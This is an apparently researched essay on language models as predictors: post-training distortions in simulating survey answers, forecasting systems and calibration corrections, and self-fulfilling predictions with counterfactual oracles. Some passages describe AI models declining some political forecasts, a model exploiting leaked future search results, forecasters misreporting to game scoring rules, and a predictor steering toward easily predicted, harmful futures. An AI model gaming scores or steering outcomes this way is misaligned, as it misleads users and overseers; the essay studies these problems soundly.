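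For example, if a post-trained model gives two options 95% and 5% and people split 80 to 20, the model is off by 15 percentage points and an even guess is off by 30. If people split 55 to 45, the model is off by 40 points and the even guess by only 5. This also makes the base models' advantage less impressive, because a model can do well when people are evenly divided by giving each option the same probability, without any information about people's choices. The best base model in the benchmark scored only 15.9, and many base models were therefore not far from an even guess.

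The comparison also depends on how researchers obtain the probabilities. Hu and colleagues used next-word probabilities for base models but asked post-trained models to write out percentages, because those models did much better that way. Shapira and colleagues used next-word probabilities for both kinds of model. Aligned models might have predicted the repeated games better if they had been asked to state percentages.

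SimBench contains more direct signs of a bias towards approved answers. On questions that measure manipulativeness or belief in conspiracy theories, even the best models often did worse than a guess that gives every answer equal probability. A model trained to avoid such traits may underestimate how many people admit to them.

### Training on human data

If post-training makes models worse at predicting people, more training on what people actually do might repair them. Suh and colleagues tried this with 3,229 questions from Pew surveys. They trained models to reproduce the share of each group that chose each answer, using a loss that works like log loss and so rewards the true shares. They then tested the models on different Pew questions and on the General Social Survey, which another organisation runs. The table shows the distance between predicted and actual answers for Llama 2 7B, where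 lower is better:

| | New Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Even guess | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Base model | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Chat model | 0.308 | 0.383 |
| Base model after survey training | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Chat model after survey training | 0.109 | 0.148 |
| Resampled human respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Before survey training, the base model barely beat a guess that gave every answer equal probability. The chat model did far worse than that guess because it often put most of its probability on a single answer. Training closed nearly all of the gap between the models on Pew questions but left a noticeable gap on the unfamiliar survey. Both models still fell well short of the human benchmark, which measures how much answers vary between samples of respondents.

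The training objective matters as much as the source of the data. When Suh and colleagues trained the base model to predict only each group's most common answer, the distance between its predictions and the survey results on new Pew questions was 0.163, compared with 0.106 when they trained it on the share of each group that gave each answer.

*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) found a similar difference with written replies, which post-trained models make longer and less varied than people do. It compared preference training, in which the human reply was always preferred to the model's own, with training the model to predict human replies directly. Direct training brought both length and variety closer to human levels in all four tests, while preference training had smaller or less consistent effects. Preference training teaches a model to favour whatever distinguishes human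 replies from its own, but doesn't train it to match how often people write each kind of reply.

Training a model on one kind of human behaviour does not automatically make it good at predicting others. Hu and colleagues tested Centaur, a Llama 3.1 70B model that other researchers had trained on laboratory experiments. It scored 8.5 on SimBench, better than the base model but well below the 16.6 of the ordinary post-trained version. Centaur kept the base model's ability to represent disagreement, while the post-trained version did better on questions where people agree.

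The most recent attempt is Chiron, which Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*. Among other tasks, it simulates participants in social science experiments. Researchers often report the effect of a treatment as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If a treatment raises the average answer by 0.5 points and people's answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, d is 0.33. If the simulated answers have a standard deviation of only 0.5, the same increase gives a d of 1.0, and the effect appears three times as large.

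Studies rarely publish each participant's answers, so Ye and colleagues took answers written by language models and edited them until their averages, spread and treatment effects matched the published results. They trained a model called Chiron on the edited answers for 63 studies. Its average error in Cohen's d was 0.224 on 25 effects from studies outside its training data. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had errors between 1.254 and 3.895.

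Ye and colleagues attribute the other models' lack of variety to preference training, but they did not test the same model before and after it. Chiron has not fully restored the variety. When it estimated people's personality traits from their Reddit posts, its scores had 57% of the spread of people's own ratings, compared with 52% for the Qwen model it started from and about 40% for the three commercial-scale models.

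## Language models that forecast events

Forecasting platforms post questions such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates by September. Each event either happens or doesn't, so anyone can later compare a model's probabilities with the outcomes. If a rule about how a model ought to sound has distorted its forecasts, the distortion should show up in its scores.

### How a forecasting system works

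The simplest method is to ask a language model for a probability, but current systems add several steps. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), Alur, Stadie and colleagues describe a system from the investment firm Bridgewater:

1. Search. Ten runs of the same language model, OpenAI's o3, research the question separately. Each run chooses its next search in light of what it has already found.
2. Independent forecasts. Each run writes out its reasoning and gives a probability.
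3. Aggregation. A supervisor, which is also a language model, looks for disagreements between the ten runs, such as different figures for how often similar events happen, and searches for evidence to settle them. If it is highly confident in its revised forecast, the system uses that. Otherwise the system uses the average of the ten.
4. Statistical correction. A formula moves the probability away from 50%.

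The system answered 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that takes yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and public datasets. Always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25. A single forecast scored 0.1182, the average of ten scored 0.1140, and the supervisor lowered this to 0.1125. Without search, the score was 0.1230.

Averaging forecasts across runs helps because the Brier score penalizes large errors heavily. If one run gives 100% and another gives 0%, their average penalty is 0.5 whether or not the event happens, while the averaged forecast of 50% has a penalty of 0.25.

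*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) uses a simpler design. After each search, the model updates a written summary with a probability, the evidence on both sides and the open questions. The system then averages the forecasts from five runs. Murphy also tried a supervisor like Bridgewater's, but plain averaging worked better.

### Hedging towards 50%

According to Alur and colleagues, the final correction is needed because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. An event with a true probability of 85% might get a forecast of 60%. In the first of their two examples, o3 gave a 60% chance that an index of US corporate bonds would rise over a month, and the index rose. This is weak evidence, because o3 had estimated that the index rises in about 61% of months, so 60% was a reasonable forecast.

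One language model forecast whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. The record had stood for 14 years, and the model calculated that it had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week. The model then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to "hedge these low-but-non-zero unknowns". Changing the prompt did little to stop such hedging.

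The correction is a form of Platt scaling:

p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

This raises the odds to the power a, so any a above 1 pushes the forecast away from 50%. Alur and colleagues set a to √3, or about 1.73. They took this value from earlier theoretical work on combining experts' forecasts rather than tuning it on the test questions. For a yes-or-no event, the formula is the same as temperature scaling with a temperature of about 0.58.

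Take a forecast of 70%. The odds are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Raising them to the power 1.73 gives 4.34, and 4.34/5.34 is about 81%. Other forecasts change as follows:

| Original forecast | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 67% |
| 70% | 81% |
| 90% | 98% |
| 97% | 99.8% |

Raising a forecast from 70% to 81% cuts the Brier penalty from 0.09 to 0.04 if the event happens, and increases it from 0.49 to 0.66 if it doesn't. The change lowers the average penalty only if events given 70% actually happen more than about 76% of the time. Moving a forecast further from 50% usually makes it worse if it was already on the wrong side.

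On the 498 questions, the correction lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The full system, which also includes the supervisor, scored the same, so the paper doesn't cleanly separate the effects of the two steps.

### Whether preference training causes hedging

Alur and colleagues think hedging probably comes from RLHF. This is plausible, since raters may prefer cautious answers, and a model trained to please them could learn to avoid strong forecasts. Hedging would then result from a normative constraint. But the paper does not test this by comparing a base model with its post-trained version.

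One of the paper's results points to another cause. The same correction also improved the forecasts of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, who were not trained with RLHF. Their best coefficient was 1.72. A likelier explanation is that combining forecasts produces a result too close to 50%. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each finds a different, independent clue that raises their forecast to 80%. Each clue multiplies the odds by 4, so someone who knew both would have odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. The average of the two forecasts is only 80%, although neither person hedged. Applying the formula with a = 2 to that average gives the same 94%.

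Bridgewater's ten runs search separately, so their average could have the same fault. This may not be the whole explanation, because the best coefficient for the AIA Forecaster was 2.27, higher than for the superforecasters.

Other language models hedge too little. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) asked several models for probabilities on questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. The stated forecasts were overconfident, like post-trained models' answers to factual questions. If preference training causes hedging, it doesn't do so in every model.

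A direct test would give a base model and its post-trained version the same questions and evidence, and compare their forecasts before any averaging. It would also have to account for the effect of the chat format.

### Refusing to forecast

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) put 287 questions to several models, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol refused to answer a few of them, mostly about politics. The subject matter suggests that they refused because of a rule about what they may say, rather than for lack of evidence.

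Wang and colleagues scored each model only on the questions it answered, so refusals carried no penalty. Counting each refusal as a forecast of 50% would have added a penalty of 0.25 each time. But a refusal doesn't give users a wrong forecast. A model that answered political questions but shifted its forecasts towards 50% would be more misleading, because users couldn't tell the shift from real uncertainty. Researchers could look for this shift by drawing a separate reliability diagram for political questions.

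### When the correction backfires

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, applied the √3 correction to forecasts that GPT-5.1 made with web search. The Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542 on 1,587 newer ForecastBench questions.

Averaging may again explain the difference. The formulas in the 2026 paper apply the correction to single forecasts, which averaging has not made less confident, although one sentence in its appendix refers to averages. The model was also different, and its prompt warned that the scoring would penalise overconfidence. The two papers don't show which of these changes mattered.

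Developers can instead fit the correction to past questions. When Dai and colleagues did this, Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score on later questions from the same platforms improved from 0.146 to 0.129. But on questions from another prediction market, Kalshi, the fitted correction raised Qwen3-32B's calibration error from 0.097 to 0.148. Murphy found small gains for Kimi K2.5 and no clear gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers therefore need to check a correction for hedging against recent outcomes whenever the model, the averaging method or the type of question changes.

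### Making related forecasts consistent

Yuan and colleagues mainly study a different kind of constraint, logical consistency. Language models usually forecast each question separately, so their answers to related questions can contradict each other. In the raw GPT-5.1 forecasts, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but the total was typically off by about 22 percentage points.

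Their example is an election in which the model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second event can't be more likely than the first. The smallest adjustment that removes the contradiction sets both to 45%. These are the total Brier penalties:

| What happens | Original (40%, 50%) | Adjusted (45%, 45%) |
|---|---|---|
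| The candidate wins by 5% or more | 0.61 | 0.605 |
| The candidate wins by 1% or more but less than 5% | 0.61 | 0.505 |
| Neither | 0.41 | 0.405 |

The adjusted forecasts do better in every row, as expected from the theorem of Predd and colleagues. But the theorem guarantees improvement only in the total score, not in the score on each question. If the true probabilities were 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and the adjustment made it worse. This matters on ForecastBench, which would score only the forecast for its own question and not the one for the related question.

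Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a model to decide which forecasts to change. The method has three steps:

1. For each original question, Claude Opus 4.7 writes related ones: the opposite event, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of broader and narrower versions of the event.
2. GPT-5.1 searches for evidence on each question and gives a probability with its reasoning.
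3. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads all the related questions, probabilities and reasoning, and produces new probabilities.

The smaller model's training loss has three parts with roughly equal weight: the Brier score on the original questions, a penalty for logical contradictions, and a penalty for moving far from the first forecasts. The researchers compared it with simpler methods:

| Method | Brier score | Change |
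|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 0.1517 | |
| Trained model | 0.1375 | −9.3% |
| Average of ten forecasts | 0.1417 | −6.6% |
| Smallest consistent adjustment | 0.1474 | −2.8% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts consistent | 0.1577 | +4.0% |

The trained model removed over 80% of the inconsistency on each of the paper's three measures. It was more accurate than the average of ten forecasts, but the difference could be due to chance.

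Most of the improvement came from training a model on real outcomes to weigh the evidence behind the forecasts, not from making the forecasts consistent. When the researchers retrained the model without the penalty for contradictions, it scored 0.1370, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 0.1375 it scored with the penalty. When they withheld the written reasoning, the score was worse, at 0.1476.

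The smallest adjustment best isolates the effect of consistency, because it uses no new evidence or training. It improved accuracy slightly, while the penalty in training made the forecasts much more consistent without measurably reducing accuracy. When GPT-5.1 revised the forecasts itself, they satisfied all the rules but were less accurate than before, which shows that consistency is not enough. Coherence rules exclude some bad sets of forecasts, but a forecaster still needs evidence to choose among the rest.

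### Confidence read from inside the model

If training has taught a model to state the wrong confidence, its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, might still contain a better estimate. Sarfati and colleagues looked for one by training a probe, a small classifier that reads these activations, to predict whether a forecast would turn out to be correct. They did not change the forecasting model.

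Eternis-Forecaster 8B answers questions, such as which court will hold a rapper's first hearing, in words and states the chance that its answer is right. It was overconfident. Its answers were right 70% of the time when it stated 93%, and 44% of the time when it stated 75%. On 302 test questions with ten attempts each, the calibration error was 0.093 for the stated confidence and 0.044 for the probe.

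The stated confidence and the probe had almost the same AUROC, at 0.758 and 0.756. The stated confidence therefore separated right answers from wrong ones as well as the probe did, but its percentages were too high. The comparison favours the probe, because the researchers fitted it to known outcomes and left the stated percentages uncorrected. Fitting a correction to those percentages might have closed much of the calibration gap. In a separate test on mathematics problems, one model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.125 after such a correction, slightly lower than the probe's 0.143.

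The evidence of unstated knowledge is stronger for another model, GLM-4.5-Air. The probe reduced its calibration error from 0.255 to 0.102 and raised the AUROC from 0.691 to 0.783. The probe still ranked answers better after the researchers excluded attempts in which the model had already written a probability during its reasoning. For a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the calibration error fell from 0.287 to 0.054, but after a similar check, the improvement in ranking could have been due to chance.

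The probe was less reliable on unfamiliar material. On questions based on Al Jazeera's news coverage, its calibration error was 0.140, compared with 0.178 for the models' stated confidence. The study doesn't show why the models overstated their confidence, so it can't separate the effect of preference training from that of other training.

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether a model's written reasoning shows what drives its forecast. They removed one news article at a time from the prompt. In 460 cases, the removal moved the stated probability by more than five percentage points, but in 107 of those the reasoning changed no more than it does between repeated runs of the same prompt. This is a problem for methods like Yuan and colleagues', which rely on written reasoning to decide between conflicting forecasts.

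### Training on what happened

Developers can also train the forecaster itself on events whose outcomes they know. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, generated 5,120 yes-or-no questions from news articles. For each question, Qwen3-32B received only information published before a cutoff date and made four forecasts. A separate model with access to later news determined what had happened. The reward was the logarithmic score, and training made the reasoning behind better-than-average forecasts more likely.

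Like the Brier rewards for question answering, this reward is a proper scoring rule, and what raters think of a forecast has no effect on it. These are the results on 293 Metaculus questions from after the training period:

| | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-235B, a larger model without this training | 0.211 | 0.191 |

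Before it was trained on outcomes, the model barely beat a constant forecast of 50%. Turtel and colleagues call this starting model "pretrained", but it already reasoned step by step on request, which comes from post-training. Comparing the model before and after training on outcomes therefore measures the benefit of that training, but gives little evidence about the effects of earlier preference training.

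The improvement doesn't carry over to every kind of question. Dai and colleagues found that the same trained model did worse than the original Qwen3-32B on Kalshi questions, with a Brier score of 0.258 against 0.238 and a calibration error of 0.159 against 0.097.

Dai and colleagues train a small second model to correct the forecaster's predictions, leaving the forecaster itself unchanged. The second model takes the question and the original forecast as input, so it can adjust forecasts differently for different kinds of questions, which a single Platt formula can't do. It learns from outcomes and human crowd forecasts. It improved Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125 and, on Kalshi, Qwen3-32B's from 0.238 to 0.228.

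### Models against people and markets

How language models compare with human forecasters depends heavily on the questions. On ForecastBench, the AIA Forecaster's Brier score of 0.1076 (lower is better) was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' 0.1110 and well ahead of the general public's 0.1451. On a harder set of 1,610 questions from active prediction markets, it scored 0.1258, worse than the market prices' 0.1106. A weighted average with two thirds of the weight on the market price and one third on the model's forecast scored 0.106, so the model's forecasts contained some information that the market prices lacked.

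Dai and colleagues report a much larger gap, with 0.061 for the human crowd and 0.125 for their best system. But they asked older models directly for a probability, with no search step. They also collected Polymarket prices from the whole period each market was open, so the crowd probably had access to later news.

In the latest of these comparisons, Wang and colleagues had models forecast events as if it were 1 July 2026, using only information published before that date. On the 54 questions that matched a Polymarket market, the leading models did about as well as the market price. The best three scored slightly better, but with so few questions, a small lead in either direction means little. Without search, every model did worse than the market.

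An agent that sees the market price faces a stricter test, because it has to improve on that price. Murphy's system scored higher than the price on market questions, but the difference could have been due to chance. It clearly beat a simple base rate on questions about data such as share prices and economic statistics.

In tests on past events, search results can also leak the answer. Alur and colleagues searched for information about a company's shares as of July 2024 and got a price from July 2025, because the web page had been updated. They estimate that about 1.65% of their search results contained later information, and that this hardly affected the score. Another model they tried used such leaks on so many questions that they discarded its apparently excellent result. In the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) decline to rank systems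 across papers, partly because many benchmark papers omit details of how they ran their tests.

Even the best models could forecast much better. In Wang and colleagues' test, the best Brier score over all the questions was about 0.17, and on about a quarter of the questions the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%. Some models trusted unofficial reports over newer official statements, and others applied correct evidence to the wrong case. Moving every forecast towards or away from 50% would not correct such mistakes.

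## Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasting benchmarks assume that a forecast does not affect the event it predicts. That is reasonable for a swimming record, but not for a newspaper's forecast that a bank will fail, because depositors may read it and withdraw their money. More than one forecast can then be calibrated. This is the hardest case for anyone who wants to keep norms out of the predictor, because the evidence alone no longer determines which forecast to publish.

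### Two correct forecasts of a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes the chance of a bank run. If the published chance is below 50%, most depositors stay calm and a run happens 20% of the time. If it is 50% or more, they rush to withdraw and a run happens 99% of the time.

Forecasts of 20% and 99% would both lie exactly on the diagonal of a reliability diagram, because runs then occur at the forecast rate. Every other forecast is wrong. For example, a forecast of 40% leads to runs 20% of the time, and a forecast of 60% leads to runs 99% of the time.

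When an event happens with the stated probability p, the expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p). This is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the 20% forecast and 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.01 for the 99% forecast. Log loss ranks them the same way, at 0.50 and 0.06. A forecaster who wants the best score and understands how depositors will react will therefore announce the run. The announcement is honest, because 99% is the true probability once the newspaper has printed it. But across a hundred such banks, it causes 79 more runs than the 20% forecast, which is also honest.

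In *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, King and Mertens argue that people are too quick to regard true predictions of this kind as faultless. The newspaper could have a perfect record and still be to blame for the runs.

### Stable points

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank judges that a loan applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default even more likely.

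A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. For a single probability, let f(q) be the chance of the event after a forecast of q. The forecast is stable if q is a fixed point of f, meaning f(q) = q. The bank run has two fixed points, 20% and 99%. A stable forecast is calibrated against the events that follow its publication, not against past events.

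Developers can reach a stable point by repeatedly retraining a model on the latest data. If the newspaper starts with a forecast of 40%, runs follow 20% of the time, so the retrained forecast is 20% and stays there. If it starts with 60%, retraining leads to 99%. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) sets out conditions that guarantee retraining will reach the same stable point from any starting model. The loss must curve upwards at a minimum rate γ, its slope must not change faster than a rate β, and the data must respond to changes in the model by less than γ/β. The last condition fails if depositors all panic when the forecast reaches 50%. The final forecast then depends on where the developers happened to start, and neither that starting point nor a good Brier score justifies causing a bank run.

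### Why proper scoring rules stop working

At least the forecaster in the bank example is honest. In general, a forecaster whose forecasts have effects can improve its score by misreporting. The expected Brier penalty for a forecast of q is

(q − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q)).

The first term penalises inaccuracy, and the second is smaller when the event is easier to predict. At a fixed point the first term is zero and flat, but the second usually still has a slope, so a small move away from the honest forecast lowers the total. The penalty λq in the first toy example worked in the same way. Setting the slope of the whole expression to zero gives

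q − f(q) = s(q − 0.5),

where s is the slope of f at q. The best-scoring forecast is therefore too extreme whenever s is positive.

Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the forecast changes a biased coin's chance of landing heads. With one choice of numbers, a forecast of q makes that chance 0.6 + 0.2q. Only a forecast of 75% matches the resulting chance, and its expected penalty is 0.1875. A forecast of 83.3% lowers the penalty to 0.1833, although the coin then lands heads only 76.7% of the time. Stronger influence widens this gap. If the chance of an event is 0.15 + 0.5q, the matching forecast is 30%, but the best-scoring forecast is 0%, after which the event still happens 15% of the time.

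Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that no proper scoring rule avoids this problem entirely. For every strictly proper rule, there are cases where only one forecast is honest and another scores better. Such cases are typical. Suppose the rule is twice differentiable and the response f is drawn at random from smooth functions, with no particular value or slope having positive probability. Then, with probability one, no forecast that gives every outcome some chance is both honest and best-scoring. The bank run is an exception because its f is flat at both fixed points, so a small exaggeration gains nothing.

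In simulations with the Brier score, Oesterheld and colleagues found that errors of more than 5–10% were common. The simulations used simple linear responses, so they do not show how large the errors would be with real readers.

For yes-or-no events, a scoring rule can be designed to bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as desired, if there is a known limit on how strongly the event responds to the forecast. But the reward for accuracy then varies enormously. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can reduce the error below a certain level. When there are several fixed points, a rule that makes forecasts nearly honest still favours either the highest or the lowest.

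*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes scoring an estimate of the gap between the forecast q and the probability f(q) that it brings about. For the Brier score, this means keeping (q − f(q))² and dropping the term that rewards predictable events. The gap is hard to estimate because a single yes-or-no outcome does not reveal f(q). But if two independent outcomes y₁ and y₂, each recorded as 0 or 1, follow the same forecast, the product (q − y₁)(q − y₂) averages (q − f(q))². Under this score, both honest forecasts of the bank run have an expected penalty of zero, so the forecaster no longer gains by announcing the run but also gains nothing by avoiding it.

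### Language models and predictable futures

Hubinger and colleagues, who want to use language models as predictors, treat self-fulfilling predictions as a major obstacle. A model's predictions do not influence the old text it is trained on, so training neither rewards nor penalises the model for taking such influence into account. As a result, nobody knows in advance how it will handle a question about the future.

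A predictive model might look for self-consistent predictions and pick the one most likely to come true. It would then favour futures that are easy to predict, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. They don't claim that models will generally maximise accuracy in this way, only that it is plausible and could be dangerous.

People would presumably refuse to carry out a plan if the model predicted that it would end in disaster. But their refusal only favours futures that look good to the people reading the prediction, who may judge the distant future badly. A prediction can also lead people to bring about an outcome that nobody wants. If a model predicts that a share price will fall, each shareholder does better by selling, so they sell and the price falls.

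### Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

A possible remedy is to change the question. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a "counterfactual oracle", a question-answering system that earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. It works as follows:

1. The oracle gives its answer, and a random event decides what happens to it.
2. Usually people read the answer, and the oracle's reward is zero whether or not it was right.
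3. Occasionally the answer stays hidden. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) calls the second step "read mode" and the third "reward mode". The oracle cannot raise its reward in either mode by influencing readers. Its best answer is the expected outcome given that nobody reads the answer, and that expected outcome does not depend on the answer it gives.

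Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learns to predict 6, and publishing this prediction raises the profit to 7.8. The self-consistent prediction, which would have matched the profit after publication, is 10.5.

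The bank run shows how serious such an error can be. Suppose a run has a 60% chance if nobody publishes a forecast. The oracle correctly answers 60%, the newspaper prints it, and the chance rises to 99%. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects that people who ask a question know they will read the answer, so an answer that assumes otherwise describes a situation that won't occur. This objection is decisive for a newspaper but weaker for a bank regulator who keeps the answer private, because the depositors never learn of it.

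The method also works only for questions that someone can settle while the oracle's answer is hidden. To ask whether a medical treatment works, researchers must be prepared to test it without seeing that answer. They also can't put the same question to a second oracle, because the first would then predict a world that the second had influenced. Hubinger and colleagues worry about a broader version of this problem, in which other AI systems guess the hidden answer and people act on their guesses. They would rather have the model predict a world with no powerful AI, but such an unlikely condition has its own dangers.

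### Asking what would happen after each action

A forecaster can also give a separate probability for each action that people might take in response. This helps even when no single forecast can be right. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%, and distancing prevents the cases. A high forecast leads to few cases and a low forecast leads to many, so both are wrong. A forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is correct whatever the officials do.

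This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. In the bank example, a forecast for each central bank policy would not meet this requirement, because depositors read the newspaper too. A forecast for each decision by the depositors would, but it would be nearly useless, since a bank run consists of those decisions.

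Conditional forecasts also need the right scoring rule, or a forecaster can get a better score by lying. Suppose an official will choose whichever of two measures has the lower forecast chance of failure. Measure A would fail 20% of the time and measure B 99% of the time. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the official chooses A and the expected Brier penalty is 0.16. If the forecaster instead gives A a 100% chance of failure and reports B honestly, the official chooses B and the expected penalty is only 0.0099. The false forecast for A is never tested because the official doesn't try A.

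Boeken and colleagues show that a suitable mix of two payments can prevent this. One payment depends on how well the decision turns out for the official, and the other on a proper scoring rule. But the first payment gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome, so the official's values become part of the score.

### Choosing between correct forecasts

If the newspaper wants its forecast to be accurate once published, it has to choose between 20% and 99%. Choosing by Brier score favours 99%, and therefore a bank run, while the result of retraining depends on the starting point. The evidence supports neither method, so the choice needs a value judgement, for example that bank runs are bad.

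A value judgement leaves calibration intact only if it chooses among forecasts that would each come true once published. A rule to publish the self-consistent forecast with the fewest bank runs selects 20%, and runs then happen 20% of the time. A rule to keep depositors as calm as possible might select 5%, which would be 15 percentage points too low.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) place this choice outside the predictor in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and its training never rewards it for the consequences of its predictions. It can estimate what would happen if a given forecast were public, and that question has one right answer for each forecast. A separate program, the scaffold, then chooses among the self-consistent forecasts by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as a lower risk of harm. If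 no forecast is self-consistent, the scaffold can choose one that comes close. The paper gives only requirements for some parts of the design, including data preparation.

Heitzig objects that a capable system could learn to exploit any freedom in how it chooses, and proposes reporting a range that follows from a rule fixed in advance. In simple cases, the range runs from the chance of the event with no forecast to the fixed point that repeated updating would reach from there. If a bank run has a 30% chance with no forecast, the range is 20–30%. If it has a 60% chance, the range is 60–99%. (This assumes that depositors react to a range on one side of 50% as they would to a single number there.)

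The rule leaves the system nothing to choose, but the people who adopt it still make a value judgement. With nervous depositors, the system forecasts a likely run even though a forecast of 20% would also have come true. Heitzig also offers a version that includes every fixed point. In a start-up example, that version gives a 10–90% chance of success, from which the founder learns very little. Heitzig accepts that choosing between the two versions is a real decision.

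The newspaper could also publish no forecast. If a run has only a 10% chance without one, even the better of the two correct forecasts doubles that chance. A regulator could still use a private estimate to prepare emergency loans. But depositors who are used to reassuring forecasts may take a missing one as a warning. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* argues that performative predictions create new responsibilities for developers, regulators and the organisations that use them, and that researchers have so far given these responsibilities little attention.

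Of these options, the arrangement proposed by Bengio and colleagues is the clearest about who decides what. The predictor estimates the effect of each possible forecast, and the people who write the scaffold's criteria are responsible for choosing between the forecasts, including the choice to stay silent. Its weakness is the limited evidence for those estimates. If the newspaper always publishes 20%, no one observes what depositors would have done after reading 99%. Heitzig lists how to estimate such untested responses as an open problem.

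## Whether to constrain the prediction or the decision

Values can sometimes guide a decision without changing the forecast behind it. A newspaper that knows how depositors will react can keep its estimates unchanged and decide only which forecast to print. Similarly, an independent fiscal body can forecast the deficit while politicians set the budget, and a planner can keep its model of the world fixed while it changes its actions.

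### From a probability to an action

Let p be the chance that an action does harm if a system allows it, and assume that blocking the action prevents the harm. A miss (allowing a harmful action) costs M, and a false alarm (blocking a harmless one) costs F. Allowing the action costs pM on average and blocking it costs (1 − p)F. Blocking is cheaper when pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

p/(1 − p) > F/M, or p > F/(F + M).

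If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is the earlier 20%, or odds of 1/4. The evidence determines p, and people's values determine F and M.

*Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule for any set of actions. If ℓ(a, y) is the loss from action a when the outcome is y, the best action minimises p·ℓ(a, 1) + (1 − p)·ℓ(a, 0). Users can apply this formula without seeing the training data.

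Calibration makes this the best way to use the forecasts. Harm follows in 30% of the cases with a 30% forecast, so the formula gives the true average loss from blocking or allowing them. No other rule based only on the forecast can do better, although a rule that uses more information might.

Now suppose training has divided the model's odds of harm by e, as in the earlier toy example. The system still blocks when the stated odds exceed 1/4, but the true odds must then exceed e/4, or about 0.68. The intended threshold of 20% has become 40.5%. The system behaves as if somebody had decided that a miss is only about 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, but nobody made that decision. Other thresholds move too:

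| Intended threshold | Actual threshold |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 40.5% |
| 50% | 73.1% |

With F = 1 and M = 4, an action with a 40% chance of harm has an expected loss of 1.6 if the system allows it and 0.6 if the system blocks it. The distorted system allows it, but anyone who inspects the decision rule still finds a 20% threshold for blocking.

### Distortions that users can and cannot undo

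Users can reverse a known, uniform shift like the one in the toy example, or get the same decisions by lowering the threshold to 8.4%. If they know the shift is uniform but not how large it is, they can estimate its size from past outcomes with Platt scaling. For rare harms, there may be too few outcomes to do this well.

Capping a prediction permanently discards information. If no output may exceed 20%, a case with a 25% risk and one with a 90% risk both get 20%, and no formula can recover the difference. The cap doesn't change decisions for a user who blocks at a 5% threshold, but for a user with a 50% threshold, the system never blocks anything.

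An uneven shift can also give cases with different risks the same forecast. Suppose training divides the odds by e in some cases and leaves the others alone, and users can't tell which are which. A stated 13.6% then covers cases with a true risk of 30% and cases with a true risk of 13.6%. If the two kinds are equally common, recalibration changes the forecast to 21.8%. The forecasts are calibrated again, but a system with a 20% threshold now blocks both kinds when it should block only the 30% cases.

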